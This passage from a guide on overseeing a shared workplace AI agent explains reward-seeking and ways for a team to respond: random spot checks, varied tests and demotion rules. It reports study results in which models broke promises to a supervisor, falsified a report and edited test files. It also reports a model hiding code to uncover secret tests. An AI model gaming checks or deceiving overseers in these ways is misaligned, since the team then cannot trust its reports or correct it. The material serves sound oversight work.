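This is a practical problem for a shared agent. Ruth may have built a good record with it on payment code by describing each fault precisely and noticing when the agent went wrong. If Karl then asks for a payment change in the same channel, the agent has the autonomy that Ruth's supervision helped it earn. The team should record who gave the agent each instruction, and require stricter approval for requests from people working outside their own field.

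### When an agent aims at the check

All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check a task. An agent that has learned to satisfy checks might break that assumption. Joel's test for double charges submits the same order twice within a second. The agent could pass it by blocking repeat orders for only one second, and the record would show a success even though a customer who clicks again after two seconds would still pay twice.

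Training can encourage this. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do what it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, the two kinds of model act identically, so good results aren't enough to distinguish them.

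The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what a model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, and trained two copies of each on invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, and made it promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

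| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The right-hand column shows how a record can mislead. The late version had mainly become more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. Someone who tested the models only while they believed that honesty was rewarded would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training had made the model more honest. The late version showed a similar gap in a second test, where it could succeed only by falsifying a report.

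Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 interpreted the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

The experiment doesn't show how often agents in companies behave this way. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, they all came from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. But finished products show signs of the same tendency. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

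The comparison with a grader is imperfect because a team's checks don't normally train the agent. But an agent that learned during training to look for whatever scores its work may treat a team's rubric the same way, and in an open workspace the agent can usually read the rubric.

How much this matters depends on the task. If customers can complete a purchase under 20 different conditions after an agent's fix, the checkout works, whatever the agent was aiming at. The danger is greater for work that can look right without being right, such as the supplier memo. A reward-seeking agent would do well on the tasks a team can check, then use the freedom it had earned to write memos that merely please the reader. This is another reason not to extend autonomy in one kind of work because of a good record in another.

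### Spot checks, varied tests and withdrawal

One reply to the objection is to check finished work at random. After the agent hands in its results, Joel picks one in ten and reviews it thoroughly. The agent can't behave better on the tasks he picks, because he picks them after they are done. If the agent produced 20 faulty results and Joel's review always finds the fault, he has an 88% chance of catching at least one. If the review finds only half the faults, the chance is 64%.

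Spot checks build a record slowly. If Joel reviews one task in ten, the agent must complete 3,000 tasks before he has 300 reviewed results. The checks also have to continue after the agent has earned more autonomy. A reward-seeking agent that expects random checks has a reason to do all its work properly, but only as long as it expects them. Once people stop reviewing, the team's only new evidence comes from faults serious enough for customers to report.

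Keeping checks secret from an agent is difficult when the team's messages are visible by default. If Joel posts in the public channel that he will look at this week's refunds on Friday, the agent can read the message. The team needs a small private space that the agent can't access, where it can record which checks it has chosen and keep unused tests. Staged tests are less useful than checks of real work, because models sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

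Varying the checks makes it harder to satisfy them without doing the job. This week Joel might drop the connection during a payment, and next week he might order from two devices at once. He could also have someone who hasn't seen the rubric judge whether the result solves the customer's problem. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will still score well. But a team only needs its checks to cover more of what it wants done, which doesn't require changing the agent's motives.

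The third reply is a demotion rule, like Weber and Taneja's, that the team sets in advance. Suppose the team goes back to approving every change if spot checks find two failures within 50 reviewed results. An agent with a true failure rate of 10% would trigger this rule in 97% of such batches, and one with a rate of 1% would trigger it in 9%. A good agent will therefore sometimes lose its autonomy by chance, but the extra reviewing usually does less harm than leaving a bad agent unchecked.

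Other events should end an agent's autonomy regardless of its failure count, including a new model or tool, or a single severe failure, which may cost more than a year of reviews. Interfering with a check is even worse. Two models that Højmark and colleagues examined had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. If Ruth finds that the checkout agent has done this once, she can't just add one failure to its total, because she no longer knows which of its earlier successes were real.
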